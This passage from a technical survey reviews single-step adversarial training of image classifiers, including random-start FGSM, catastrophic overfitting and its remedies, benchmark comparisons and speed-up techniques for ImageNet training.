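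With a random start, robust accuracy rose with the step size up to 10/255, but steps larger than 11/255 reduced it to 0%. The recommended step size is therefore close to those that cause collapse, so anyone who changes the schedule or the architecture should check robust accuracy against PGD during training. A five-step attack on one training minibatch per epoch is enough to detect a collapse.

### An earlier random start

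Tramèr and colleagues had already proposed a random step before the gradient step, mainly as a stronger attack. Their attack, R+FGSM, moves each input value up or down at random, then moves it in the direction of the gradient's sign. The step sizes can vary, but on ImageNet they used ε/2 for both, so each value changes by −ε, 0 or +ε. A network they trained on R+FGSM examples from MNIST was over 90% accurate on such examples but only 18.0% accurate under PGD-20.

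Wong and colleagues varied the start and the step separately to find which difference mattered. They trained ten networks on MNIST for each combination, with ε = 0.3 and pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Start | Step | Robust accuracy, mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.15 | 0.15 | 34.6% ± 36.1 |
| ±0.15 | 0.30 | 26.5% ± 32.5 |
| Uniform, −0.3 to 0.3 | 0.15 | 72.9% ± 10.4 |
| Uniform, −0.3 to 0.3 | 0.30 | 86.2% ± 0.8 |

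Most of the improvement came from drawing the start uniformly. The longer step helped only in combination with a uniform start, since the 8-point drop in the second row is well within the noise. The standard deviation of 36 points implies that R+FGSM training sometimes worked and sometimes collapsed, so a single run could have suggested either that the method works or that it fails.

### Why the random start helps

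Wong and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples "need to span the entire threat model". If training perturbations only take the values −ε, 0 and +ε, the network may become robust only at those values. Consistent with this, when they attacked a collapsed network with PGD, the perturbations tended to lie further inside the permitted region than when they attacked one that had not collapsed.

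Their own ablation counts against this. If the first perturbation is zero, as in free training, full steps from a carried-over perturbation also produce only −ε, 0 and +ε, yet the network trained with these steps reached 42.4%.

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tested the idea by training with PGD-10 on CIFAR-10. They set every entry of the final perturbation to −ε or +ε, so the network never trained on values in between. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD-10 training.

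They proposed instead that the random start helps by making perturbations shorter. FGSM assumes that the loss is nearly linear between the start and the end of the step, and this is a better approximation over short distances. For a uniform start, the average squared entry of the perturbation is

ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)

With α = 1.25ε, the root-mean-square perturbation per coordinate is 0.89ε, or about 7/255 when ε = 8/255. If the random start helps by shortening the perturbation, plain FGSM with a 7/255 step should do just as well. It reached 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for plain FGSM with the full 8/255 step, all with early stopping.

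This is strong evidence that CIFAR-10 training at 8/255 doesn't need randomness. But perturbation length can't be the whole explanation. The same calculation for the MNIST experiment gives typical entries of 0.71ε for R+FGSM, which often collapsed, and 0.82ε for the uniform start with the full step, which never did. (This ignores clipping to valid pixel values, which shortens many perturbations on MNIST.) A later method, N-FGSM, is further evidence against length as the whole explanation. According to *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026), it prevents collapse by using stronger noise and removing the clipping, both of which make perturbations longer.

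### Exact verification on MNIST

A network trained with a weak attack could look robust only because the test attack also fails to find adversarial examples that exist. Wong and colleagues used mixed-integer programming to rule this out for small MNIST networks. This method can determine exactly whether any permitted perturbation changes the predicted label. They trained one network with fast training and one with PGD-40, both at ε = 0.3.

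| Training | PGD, ε = 0.3 | PGD, ε = 0.1 | Exact, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-40 | 89.9% | 97.7% | 96.7% |
| Fast | 88.8% | 97.5% | 96.8% |

At a perturbation limit of 0.1, the fast network really is robust, and PGD overestimated its robustness by less than a percentage point. The computation that showed this was too large to run at 0.3, the limit used in training, or on any network trained on a larger dataset.

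MNIST is also an unusually easy case. Tramèr and colleagues point out that over 80% of the pixels in an average image are pure black or pure white. They made an ordinary network about as robust as an adversarially trained one by rounding every pixel to black or white, with at most 11.4% error under an iterative attack at 0.3. The verification shows that single-step training can produce true robustness, but it is little guide to how much robustness to expect on photographs.

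### ImageNet: the comparison with Free-4

Wong and colleagues compared fast training with their own runs of Free-4, using the same architecture, hardware and test (PGD-50 with ten restarts).

| Limit | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust share of correctly classified images | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Fast | 60.9% | 43.4% | 71% | 12.1 |
| 2/255 | Free-4 | 64.4% | 43.3% | 67% | 52.2 |
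| 4/255 | Fast | 55.5% | 30.2% | 54% | 12.1 |
| 4/255 | Free-4 | 60.4% | 31.1% | 51% | 52.2 |

At 2/255, the methods have about the same robust accuracy. At 4/255, Free-4 leads by 0.9 percentage points, about three times the standard error for 50,000 images, so the difference between these two networks is probably real. It is less clear whether the difference would hold in a second training run.

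The larger difference is in clean accuracy, where fast training loses 3.5 points at 2/255 and 5.0 at 4/255. That means roughly 1,700 and 2,500 more mistakes on the unaltered photographs in the validation set. For a classifier that rarely faces an attacker, the 5 points lost at 4/255 may matter more than the 40 hours saved. In the abstract in their conference record, Wong and colleagues report 43% robust accuracy at 2/255 in 12 hours, but not the clean accuracy or the results at 4/255.

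The short schedule is a more likely cause of this loss than the random start. On CIFAR-10, where both methods used similarly shortened schedules, fast training had higher clean accuracy than free training (83.8% against 78.4%) and the same robust accuracy. On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues also ran free training with their short schedule, using three repeats per minibatch and the same number of passes as fast training. At 4/255, its robust accuracy was at most 27.8%, compared with 30.2% for fast training. Its reported clean accuracy was about 50%, but the paper lists identical figures for runs half as long, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

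This test gives both methods equal computation, unlike the original comparison of free training with PGD-2, and fast training does better than free training. The test isn't quite fair, however, because the schedule was designed for fast training, and Wong and colleagues warn that tuning might help free training.

### Bilateral adversarial training

Wang and Zhang had shown in 2018 that a random start makes single-step training effective on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, their network trained on plain FGSM had 0.0% accuracy under PGD-7, and the one trained with a uniform random start had 48.0%. Wong and colleagues cite the paper for a different result, about taking fewer and larger attack steps.

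The random start was only one part of Wang and Zhang's method, bilateral adversarial training, which perturbs both the image and the label. For the image, it uses a targeted step towards the most confusing class, meaning the wrong class to which the network gives the highest probability. For the label, it takes some of the weight from the correct class and spreads it over the wrong ones. If the network gives wrong class k a probability of p_k, that class receives a share proportional to

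v_k − v_min + γ, with v_k = −log p_k

where v_min is the value for the most confusing class and γ is a small constant such as 0.01. The least likely classes get the most weight, because those changes raise the loss most, and the most confusing class gets almost none. A setting β keeps the correct class's weight at least β times that of any other class. On ImageNet, β was 100. If the weight were spread evenly, the correct class would keep only 9% of it, and each of the 999 others would get 0.09%.

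ImageNet required two attack steps despite the random start. Training a ResNet-50 this way took about two days on eight GPUs, or roughly 380 GPU-hours. By the K + 1 rule, the 100 training epochs count as 300 epoch-equivalents, compared with 3,410 for Xie and colleagues' PGD-30 runs.

Wang and Zhang's ResNet-152 was roughly as accurate as Xie and colleagues' under a non-targeted PGD-100 attack, but when the attack used randomly chosen target classes, its accuracy was only 26.6%, while theirs was 41.7%. Xie and colleagues had trained on random targets, which probably explains part of the gap, but they also used 15 times as many attack steps. Wang and Zhang report that their ImageNet training did very badly without the altered labels, so the non-targeted result isn't evidence that a weak image attack is enough by itself.

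### Euclidean limits

*Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* adapts the fast method to perturbations of limited Euclidean length. The attack starts at a random point in a ball of radius ε and takes a step of length 1.5ε along the gradient instead of its sign. If the resulting perturbation is longer than ε, the method scales it back to ε.

The geometry differs from the ℓ∞ case. In 150,528 dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume is near its surface, so the random start already has a length close to ε. The start is also almost perpendicular to the gradient, so the perturbation is about 1.8ε long after the step. Scaling it back to length ε puts practically every perturbation on the boundary, but each one keeps a sizeable random part.

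The experiments used a ResNet-50 on Restricted ImageNet, with 257,735 training images, pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 3. On two V100s, 150 epochs took 17.7 hours with ordinary training, 39.8 with the fast method and 127.5 with PGD-7. Under PGD-20 with ten restarts, the fast network was more accurate than the PGD-7 network against small perturbations and less accurate against large ones. The paper's description of the method as a useful approximation seems fair. The test used the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on the same validation images, so we can't tell from it whether robustness would have lasted to the end of training.

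### Is a weak attack enough for training?

Wong and colleagues concluded that "defenders don't need strong adversaries during training". An attack used in training only has to push the weights in a useful direction. Evaluation still needs strong attacks, because weak ones exaggerate robustness.

Wang and Zhang had found some support for this on CIFAR-10. They trained one network with seven attack steps of 2/255 and another with two steps of 8/255. Under PGD-100, the first had 47.2% accuracy and the second 46.2%, so training with the weaker attack lowered accuracy by only one percentage point.

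Single-step training loses more robust accuracy. Wong and colleagues compared their 46.1% on CIFAR-10 with a published 45.8% for PGD-7 training, but that network had a different architecture and was tested against a weaker attack. Their own PGD-7 network, with the same architecture as their fast-trained network and a short schedule, reached 50.7%. Fast training was about 5 points worse, so their claim that it is "as effective" as PGD training is too generous.

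The gap between fast training and PGD training grows with the perturbation limit. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the random start extended the range in which FGSM training works on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, and that robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255. Early stopping kept robust accuracy above zero, but at 16/255 fast training reached only 22.2%, compared with 30.7% for PGD-10. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) also reports that the random start works only for relatively small limits, such as 8/255. The usual ImageNet limits of 2/255 and 4/255 are lower, which may be why fast training succeeded at those limits while Wang and Zhang's one-step attempt at 16/255 failed.

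The more recent *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares over twenty methods using the same code, networks and schedules. Pan and Yao trained each method three times on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and chose checkpoints using held-out images. Under PGD-50, fast training averaged 48.3% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, and took 32 minutes. PGD training with the same weight averaging reached 54.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and took 117 minutes. Fast training was also less accurate on clean images, at 77.7% against 82.4%, and its robustness was much less predictable, even with checkpoint selection.

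Yet results from the same benchmark suggest that a single attack step can be enough on CIFAR-10, though not with a random start alone. LIET, a newer single-step method that withholds label information during training, reached 56.0% under PGD-50 in 43 minutes and was only half a point behind PGD training under AutoAttack.

There is less evidence for ImageNet, because Wong and colleagues compared fast training only with free training on that dataset. The closest multi-step result is Shafahi and colleagues' PGD-2 ResNet-50. At 4/255, fast training scores 8.6 points lower than this model in clean accuracy and 6.1 points lower in robust accuracy, but it used only about a ninth as many passes. A PGD-2 run of ten epochs would take the same 30 epoch-equivalents as fast training and would separate the effect of the weaker attack from that of the shorter training.

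## Catastrophic overfitting in single-step training

In catastrophic overfitting, a network loses almost all its robustness to multi-step attacks partway through single-step training, often within one epoch. Clean accuracy and accuracy under the one-step training attack both stay high, so the problem doesn't show up in an ordinary training log. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the fast method at 16/255. The final network had 80.8% accuracy on clean images, 76.6% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD-10.

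### Detecting a collapse

Robust overfitting also lowers robust accuracy on unseen images, but the model stays robust on the training images. After catastrophic overfitting, a multi-step attack fools the model on nearly all the training images too. Researchers can therefore tell the two problems apart by attacking some training images with more steps than the training attack uses.

Wong and colleagues' check for catastrophic overfitting takes little compute. After each epoch, it runs five-step PGD on a single training minibatch and stops training if accuracy under the attack has dropped sharply. With 256 ImageNet images, the attack takes 1,280 forward-backward passes, or 0.05% of the 2.56 million in an epoch of fast training. At 30% accuracy, the standard error on 256 images is about 3 percentage points, small enough to recognise a fall to zero. Stopping saves the weights from before the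 collapse, but it can leave the network undertrained, as it did in their runs that started the perturbation at zero.

A PGD test with too few steps can miss a collapse in robust accuracy. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tested a CIFAR-10 network with three PGD steps of 2/255. Robust accuracy on this test rose to 86% while accuracy under PGD-10 was collapsing. Three steps of this size cover only 6/255, less than the perturbation limit of 8/255, whereas five cover 10/255.

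Even PGD-10 sometimes misses catastrophic overfitting. Pan and Yao used it on held-out images to choose checkpoints for every method in their FastAT Benchmark. One method, ELLE, penalises a loss that is far from linear around the training images. Its three CIFAR-10 runs averaged 50.7% under PGD-10 (standard deviation 3.5 points) and 32.5% under AutoAttack (standard deviation 25.3 points). These figures imply that one run scored below 10% under AutoAttack, although all three scored at least 46% under PGD-10. Frequent PGD checks are useful during training, but the finished network should still be tested with a stronger attack.

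### The course of a collapse

Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255, using three random seeds, and saved the weights every 100 batches. Each run collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. In the 100 batches around one collapse, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

With checkpoints every 25 batches, the steepest part of the fall took about 75 batches. *SORA*, a 2026 paper on an adaptive single-step method, describes the collapse as affecting all images. Pan found that it doesn't affect them all at once. Among 1,000 held-out images, 16% of those that were robust at first became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. In these images, the correct class tended to have only a small lead over the highest-scoring wrong class. Images became vulnerable in a similar order in a second training run.

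### Too little variety in the perturbations

Wong and colleagues attributed catastrophic overfitting to training perturbations that cover too little of the permitted region. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cast doubt on this explanation by training a robust network on CIFAR-10 with PGD perturbations rounded to ±ε. Free training's results on ImageNet also count against it, because steps of size ε starting from zero leave each entry of the perturbation at −ε, 0 or +ε, apart from clipping to valid pixel values. Training can therefore produce a robust network without covering the interior of the region, at least when it uses several gradient steps to compute each perturbation.

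*SORA* proposes a narrower version, epsilon overfitting, in which the network adapts to the particular distance the attack travels. After a collapse at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, accuracy against FGSM was high for steps of 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. The larger step was less harmful than the smaller one in the same direction, so the loss must rise and then fall along that direction. PGD can stop at the harmful distances, which the training attack skips.

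This describes a collapsed network well, but the paper's own ablation gives little evidence that variety is the cure. SORA adapts the size of the attack step during training and also draws a random step for each colour value. On PathMNIST, a dataset of small biomedical images, it reached 45.6% accuracy under PGD-10. Removing the random draw lowered accuracy only to 45.4%, while removing the adaptive step size lowered it to 17.2%.

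### Loss of local linearity, and GradAlign

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed that single-step training fails when the loss stops being approximately linear within the permitted region. If the gradient changes direction along the attack's single step, that step may end where the loss is low, and the network then trains on a harmless image.

GradAlign, their remedy, penalises this change of direction. For each image, it adds the following term to the training loss:

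λ · [1 − cos(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y), ∇ₓ L(θ, x + η, y))]

Here η is random noise drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε for each colour value, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. A linear loss has the same gradient everywhere, so its penalty is zero.

GradAlign's penalty slows training because it contains gradients with respect to the image, which must be differentiated again with respect to the weights. In Pan and Yao's timings, GradAlign took three times as long as fast training on CIFAR-10 and 4.4 times as long on Tiny ImageNet. On Tiny ImageNet it was also slower than multi-step PGD training, taking 599 minutes compared with 476, and less robust.

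Measurements during training are consistent with the linearity explanation. In Pan's runs, the cosine between the training attack's direction and a PGD attack's direction fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and robust accuracy dropped only after that. *SORA* tracks PertAlign, the cosine between two gradients with respect to the image, one from the attack step and the other from the weight update on the resulting adversarial image. Single-step training already runs both passes, so PertAlign adds almost no computation. In one CIFAR-10 run, it began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM accuracy and PGD accuracy visibly diverged.

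A warning sign that appears before catastrophic overfitting could still be a symptom of some other cause. GradAlign is better evidence because it changes the gradient alignment directly. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 runs, it raised AutoAttack accuracy to 48.0%, from 43.1% with fast training. At a perturbation limit of 16/255, however, all three GradAlign runs by Zhao and colleagues collapsed to 0.0% accuracy under PGD-10. A stronger penalty might have prevented this, but a method that must be retuned for each perturbation limit is harder to use.

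### Drift in the weights

Local linearity explains how the attack fails, but not why training doesn't repair the damage. To investigate this, Pan examined the weights. Each run kept a running average of its weights, and the accuracy of the averaged network under PGD-10 stayed at 44% to 46% throughout the collapse. Pan then measured the network at points along a straight line from the average to the current weights. After the collapse, the training loss varied by at most 7.5% along this line, while accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value.

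The training loss therefore gives almost no gradient back towards the robust weights. Pan argues that random variation between minibatches lets the weights drift in this direction, and that averaging cancels much of the drift.

The argument is incomplete. The linearity explanation also predicts a flat training loss, because the loss is measured only on images from an attack that no longer works. The averaging argument also assumes that the drift has no preferred direction, but Pan acknowledges that under plain FGSM it does, and that the average eventually moves with it. The paper's detailed measurements of collapse are for plain FGSM, so something must be pushing those weights towards collapse.

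The proposed remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. Pan added it to a single-step method that penalises differences between the network's outputs for clean and adversarial images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, two of four runs without the reset collapsed to about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. With the reset, all four runs reached 50.2% to 50.6%.

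The timing of the reset is critical. In one run, a threshold of 10 points delayed it by one epoch. By then the average had deteriorated too, and the final AutoAttack accuracy was 7.9%. The reset also did little for plain FGSM, which reached only 38.3%. It never triggered in the main runs on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, so the good results there (27.2% and 20.5%) come from the underlying method. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%, and that adding measurements during training changed which seeds collapsed.

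### Patterns that reveal the label

In a backdoor attack, someone plants a small pattern in training images so that the network learns to give a chosen label whenever the pattern appears. Zhao and colleagues propose that FGSM perturbations contain similar patterns, different for each class, and that a network undergoing catastrophic overfitting learns to recognise them. Kurakin and colleagues gave a similar explanation in 2016 for networks that were more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones.

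To test the idea, they added a term that penalizes similarity between each perturbation and the running average for its class. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, fast training with this term ended with 34.0% accuracy under PGD-10, compared with 0.0% without it. The term also prevented collapse on CIFAR-100 and with a second architecture.

Zhao and colleagues' other measurements support this explanation less well. Perturbations for different classes were distinct in the stable network but overlapped completely in the collapsed one. If the network read the label from the perturbation, one would expect the classes to become easier to tell apart after a collapse. They answer that the class-specific part is only a small component of the perturbation. That may be right, but it makes the explanation hard to test by looking at the perturbations.

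The comparison with backdoors suggested two remedies. After one epoch of training on clean images, fast training could restore a collapsed network's robustness, but collapse tended to recur. A more lasting remedy was to penalise weights whose size was far from their layer's average, because collapsed networks had more of these outliers. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, all three runs with this penalty stayed stable and ended at 36.2% accuracy under PGD-10 and 15.7% under AutoAttack. An ordinary penalty on large weights didn't prevent collapse, and clipping the outliers prevented it only sometimes.

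Zhao and colleagues suspect that the outliers form a separate pathway through the network for adversarial images. Pan's results suggest that the damage is more widespread. In one collapsed network, restoring the fifth of the weight arrays that had changed most raised PGD-10 accuracy from 4.3% to 13.3%, far short of the original 40.9%. Pan restored whole arrays rather than individual outliers, so the two findings don't strictly conflict.

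### Low-confidence images

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, tested whether some images contribute more to the collapse than others. They divided each CIFAR-10 minibatch into four groups by the network's confidence in the correct class, then raised the perturbation limit from 8/255 to 16/255 for one group at a time. Training tolerated the higher limit for high-confidence images, but raising it for low-confidence images, most of which the network already misclassified, could cause a collapse. This fits Pan's finding that images the network classifies correctly by only a small margin become vulnerable first.

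Their method, DDG, therefore gives low-confidence images a smaller limit and high-confidence images a larger one, between 4/255 and 12/255. With the published settings and 128 images per minibatch, only about eight images at each end of the confidence range get a markedly different limit, and the rest stay at 8/255. DDG also adjusts the training labels of misclassified images and penalises abrupt changes in the network's output.

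On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DDG reached 60.4% under PGD-10, compared with 56.4% for TDAT, the method it builds on. This 4-point gain disappeared under AutoAttack, where the scores were 48.08% and 48.06%, so DDG probably makes the network harder for PGD to attack without making it more robust. The results on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are similar, with AutoAttack differences of −0.1 and +0.2 points. DDG's final and best checkpoints have nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, so it seems to prevent collapse there.

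### Changing the training attack

Several remedies avoid GradAlign's second derivatives by changing the attack or the response to it. N-FGSM draws its starting noise from a range wider than ±ε and doesn't clip the resulting perturbation to ±ε. With an ε of 4/255, noise of up to 2ε and a step of ε, a colour value of 120 might rise to 126 after the noise and 130 after the step, although an attacker at test time could raise it only to 124. The stronger noise makes it harder for the network to adapt to one fixed perturbation size. In Pan and Yao's timings, N-FGSM took about as long as fast training.

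AAER, by Lin and colleagues, penalises abnormal adversarial examples, which have a lower loss than the clean image because the attack has made them easier to classify. *SORA* reports that such examples become more common during a collapse, so the penalty targets a symptom of the failing attack. The penalty doesn't always work. On Tiny ImageNet, the FastAT Benchmark's version averaged 8.7% accuracy under AutoAttack with a standard deviation of 11.7 points, which implies that at least one run ended with almost no robustness.

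Li and colleagues proposed switching temporarily to PGD when a check shows that collapse has begun. The multi-step attack again produces images that fool the model, which the single-step attack can no longer do. The switch adds little computation if it is rare. If 5% of minibatches used PGD-7, with eight passes each, the average would rise from 2 passes per image to 2.3. If collapse kept returning, the amount of computation would approach that of PGD training.

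SORA tries to prevent the attack from overshooting in the first place. It compares the gradient before the attack step with the gradient at the resulting adversarial image and computes v, a running average that is close to 1 when the loss is nearly linear and lower when it curves. The largest step for the next minibatch is

α* = min(2ε, 0.02 / (1 − v))

with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. (If v reaches 1, the step is 2ε.) At ε = 8/255, a v of 0.5 gives a step of about 10/255, while a v of 0 gives about 5/255. Above roughly 0.68, the step stays at its maximum of 16/255. Each colour value then moves by a random amount between zero and α*. The method uses information from the previous minibatch, so it needs no extra passes.

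On CIFAR-10, the step size stayed at its maximum almost throughout, so adapting it can have made little difference. On PathMNIST, it changed constantly, and SORA reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.9% for both N-FGSM and AAER. The comparison used one fixed configuration per method, but a search for better settings found none that let the older methods do well on PathMNIST without doing much worse elsewhere.

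### The FastAT Benchmark

Comparisons between these remedies are hard to trust when each paper uses its own schedule and architecture. Pan and Yao avoid this problem by using shared code and settings. The table gives the average accuracy they report under AutoAttack over three runs, and training time on Tiny ImageNet. All results are at 8/255.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Minutes, Tiny ImageNet |
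|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 135 |
| Fast training | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 135 |
| Free training | 44.3% | 21.8% | 13.5% | 138 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% | 136 |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 599 |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 255 |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 191 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 476 |

N-FGSM beats fast training on all three datasets and takes practically the same training time, so there is little reason to prefer the original random start at this limit. LIET roughly matches PGD on Tiny ImageNet in 40% of the time. Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. It is fairer to say that they match it, because every fast method in the benchmark used weight averaging, and PGD without it reached only 44.3% on CIFAR-10.

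The scores understate how often training collapses, because Pan and Yao tested the best checkpoint of each run and used averaged weights. Averaged weights lose their robustness later than the current weights, or not at all, which is why plain FGSM still scored 37.3% on CIFAR-10. Someone who used the final weights instead could get a network with no robustness.

A method that does well on CIFAR-10 may also not do well on harder datasets. NuAT, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images, nearly matched PGD on CIFAR-10 but did worse than plain FGSM on the two harder datasets. Pan traced this to the strength of the penalty, which has to be much lower on those datasets.

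Memory could be another obstacle on ImageNet. FGSM-PGI starts each attack from information gathered earlier in training. It reached 19.6% on Tiny ImageNet but needed 18.6 GB of GPU memory, compared with 4.6 GB for fast training, probably because it stores perturbations for individual training images. At four bytes per colour value, storing one perturbation for every cropped image in the full ImageNet training set would take about 770 GB.

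### What is known about ImageNet

The results above come from the following datasets and perturbation limits:

| Remedy | Datasets | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Random start (fast training) | Full ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | 2/255 and 4/255 on ImageNet, mainly 8/255 elsewhere |
| GradAlign | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | 8/255, and 16/255 on CIFAR-10 |
| N-FGSM, AAER | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, ImageNet-100 | 8/255 |
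| Switching to PGD | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | 8/255 |
| Reset to averaged weights | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | 8/255 |
| Penalty on outlier weights | CIFAR-10 | 16/255 |
| DDG, LIET | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | 8/255 |
| SORA | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, ImageNet-100, two biomedical datasets | 8/255 |

ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 of the 1,000 classes, is the closest of the smaller datasets to full ImageNet. *SORA* reports results on it for a PreActResNet-18, a close relative of the ResNet-18:

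| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 49.4% | 15.5% |
| AAER | 48.3% | 17.2% |
| SORA | 57.3% | 18.6% |

Plain FGSM clearly failed, and the three remedies avoided a complete collapse. SORA beat AAER only slightly in robust accuracy but by 9 points in clean accuracy. The table includes neither fast training nor PGD, so it doesn't show whether the original random start would have been enough to prevent the collapse, or how much robustness the single-step methods lost relative to PGD.

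The evidence about fast training on full ImageNet at 2/255 and 4/255 is reassuring. Wong and colleagues' finished networks kept enough accuracy under PGD-50 to rule out a collapse in those runs. Peng and colleagues relied on fast training in their search, and none of the 20 ResNet-50 variants in their main comparison had the near-zero score of a collapsed network.

The small perturbation limits are the most plausible reason, since the gradient is less likely to change direction over a shorter step. The short schedule is a weaker explanation because 15 epochs on ImageNet take about 75,000 weight updates at 256 images per minibatch, while Pan's CIFAR-10 networks collapsed after about 7,300 to 8,000.

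Single-step training failed on full ImageNet for Wang and Zhang and for Kurakin and colleagues. Both groups trained with perturbations of up to 16/255, and Kurakin and colleagues also used no random start. Anyone who trains at 8/255 or above, or changes the architecture or the schedule, has much less evidence to rely on and should run the PGD check every epoch.

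## Short schedules, low precision, small images and large batches

The fast ImageNet runs that avoided catastrophic overfitting took 12 hours, compared with 52 for Free-4. The single-step attack explains only part of this difference. Wong and colleagues also used several techniques that speed up ordinary training, most of which would also work with other attacks.

Some of these techniques save time by reducing the total computation, either through fewer forward-backward passes or less computation per pass. Others spread the computation over more processors, so training finishes sooner but takes at least as many GPU-hours. If a job takes 100 hours on one GPU and 12 hours on ten, elapsed time falls by 88% while GPU-hours rise from 100 to 120. The cluster runs of 2018 and 2019 relied on spreading the work, but a laboratory with four GPUs can benefit only from reducing the computation.

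### Techniques from a speed competition

DAWNBench was a competition to train standard classifiers to a fixed accuracy as quickly or cheaply as possible. The best entries trained in minutes on CIFAR-10 and in hours on ImageNet. Wong and colleagues adopted four techniques from these entries.

The most important technique for shortening training is a cyclic learning rate. A common ImageNet schedule holds the learning rate constant for tens of epochs, divides it by ten, and repeats. In the cyclic schedule, the rate rises linearly from zero to a maximum and then falls back to zero. In Wong and colleagues' 30-epoch CIFAR-10 runs, for example, it peaked at 0.2 after 15 epochs. The high rates let the weights change a lot in few updates, and the decline lets them settle. To choose the maximum, Wong and colleagues looked for the highest rate at which the training loss didn't diverge.

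They then looked for the shortest schedule with which each method reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Method | Visits per image | Passes per visit | Epoch-equivalents | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | 10 | 8 | 80 | 17.5 |
| Free-8 | 10 | 8 | 80 | 17.4 |
| Fast | 15 | 2 | 30 | 6.3 |

With a good schedule, PGD-7 needs only ten epochs and takes no longer than free training. This removes much of the original reason for using free training, at least on CIFAR-10.

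Wong and colleagues compare 6 minutes for fast training with 10 hours for free training in their abstract, but the attack accounts for only a small part of that gap. The original free training code took 674 minutes on their hardware, about 106 times as long as fast training. Each epoch-equivalent took 15 times as long as in their own version of free training, probably because the original code used a different network and higher numerical precision. The longer schedule contributed a factor of 2.6, and the choice between free and fast training contributed a factor of only 2.8.

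Mixed-precision arithmetic also speeds up each pass. Networks normally calculate with 32-bit numbers, but mixed precision uses 16-bit numbers for most operations and keeps 32 bits where rounding errors would do harm. Many GPUs have special circuits for 16-bit arithmetic, and the shorter numbers take less memory.

The main danger of 16-bit arithmetic is that numbers smaller than about 0.00000006 round to zero, and gradients are often very small. The usual remedy is to multiply the loss by a large positive constant before the backward pass and divide the weight gradients by the same constant afterwards. This also protects the attack, because a gradient that rounds to zero has no sign and the attack would leave that colour value unchanged. The scaling doesn't change the sign of the gradient. Balaji and colleagues used 16-bit numbers for the attacks in training but 32-bit numbers for those in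 testing. This is sensible because a rounding failure during a test would make the network look more robust than it is.

Progressive resizing trains on small images first and larger ones later. A ResNet can process images of different sizes with the same weights, and the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels. Small images also leave memory free, so Wong and colleagues used larger minibatches in the early epochs.

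Their last change was to exempt the batch normalisation layers from weight decay, which pulls each weight slightly towards zero at every update. The exemption doesn't make an epoch faster, so it must be meant to reach good accuracy in fewer epochs. They report no ImageNet run that isolates its effect.

### The phases of the 12-hour run

The ImageNet run has three phases, and the learning rate drops by a further factor of ten in both the second and the third. All times are for four RTX 2080 Ti cards.

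| Phase | Epochs | Image size | Minutes per epoch, single precision | Minutes per epoch, mixed precision | Hours, mixed precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | resized to 160 pixels | 22.7 | 20.1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 6 | resized to 352 pixels | 66.0 | 53.4 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 3 | whole image | 114.5 | 95.9 | 4.8 |

The network probably trained on crops of the photographs resized to 160 and 352 pixels, not on the full resized images. An image 352 pixels square has 4.8 times as many pixels as one 160 pixels square, yet in single precision an epoch of the second phase took only 2.9 times as long as one of the first. An epoch of the third phase took 5.1 times as long as one of the first. Crops of 128, 224 and 288 pixels, for example, would give pixel ratios of 3.1 and 5.1, close to the measured time ratios. In mixed precision, free training, which uses 224-pixel crops, took 25 minutes per pass over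 the training set, close to the 27 minutes of the second phase.

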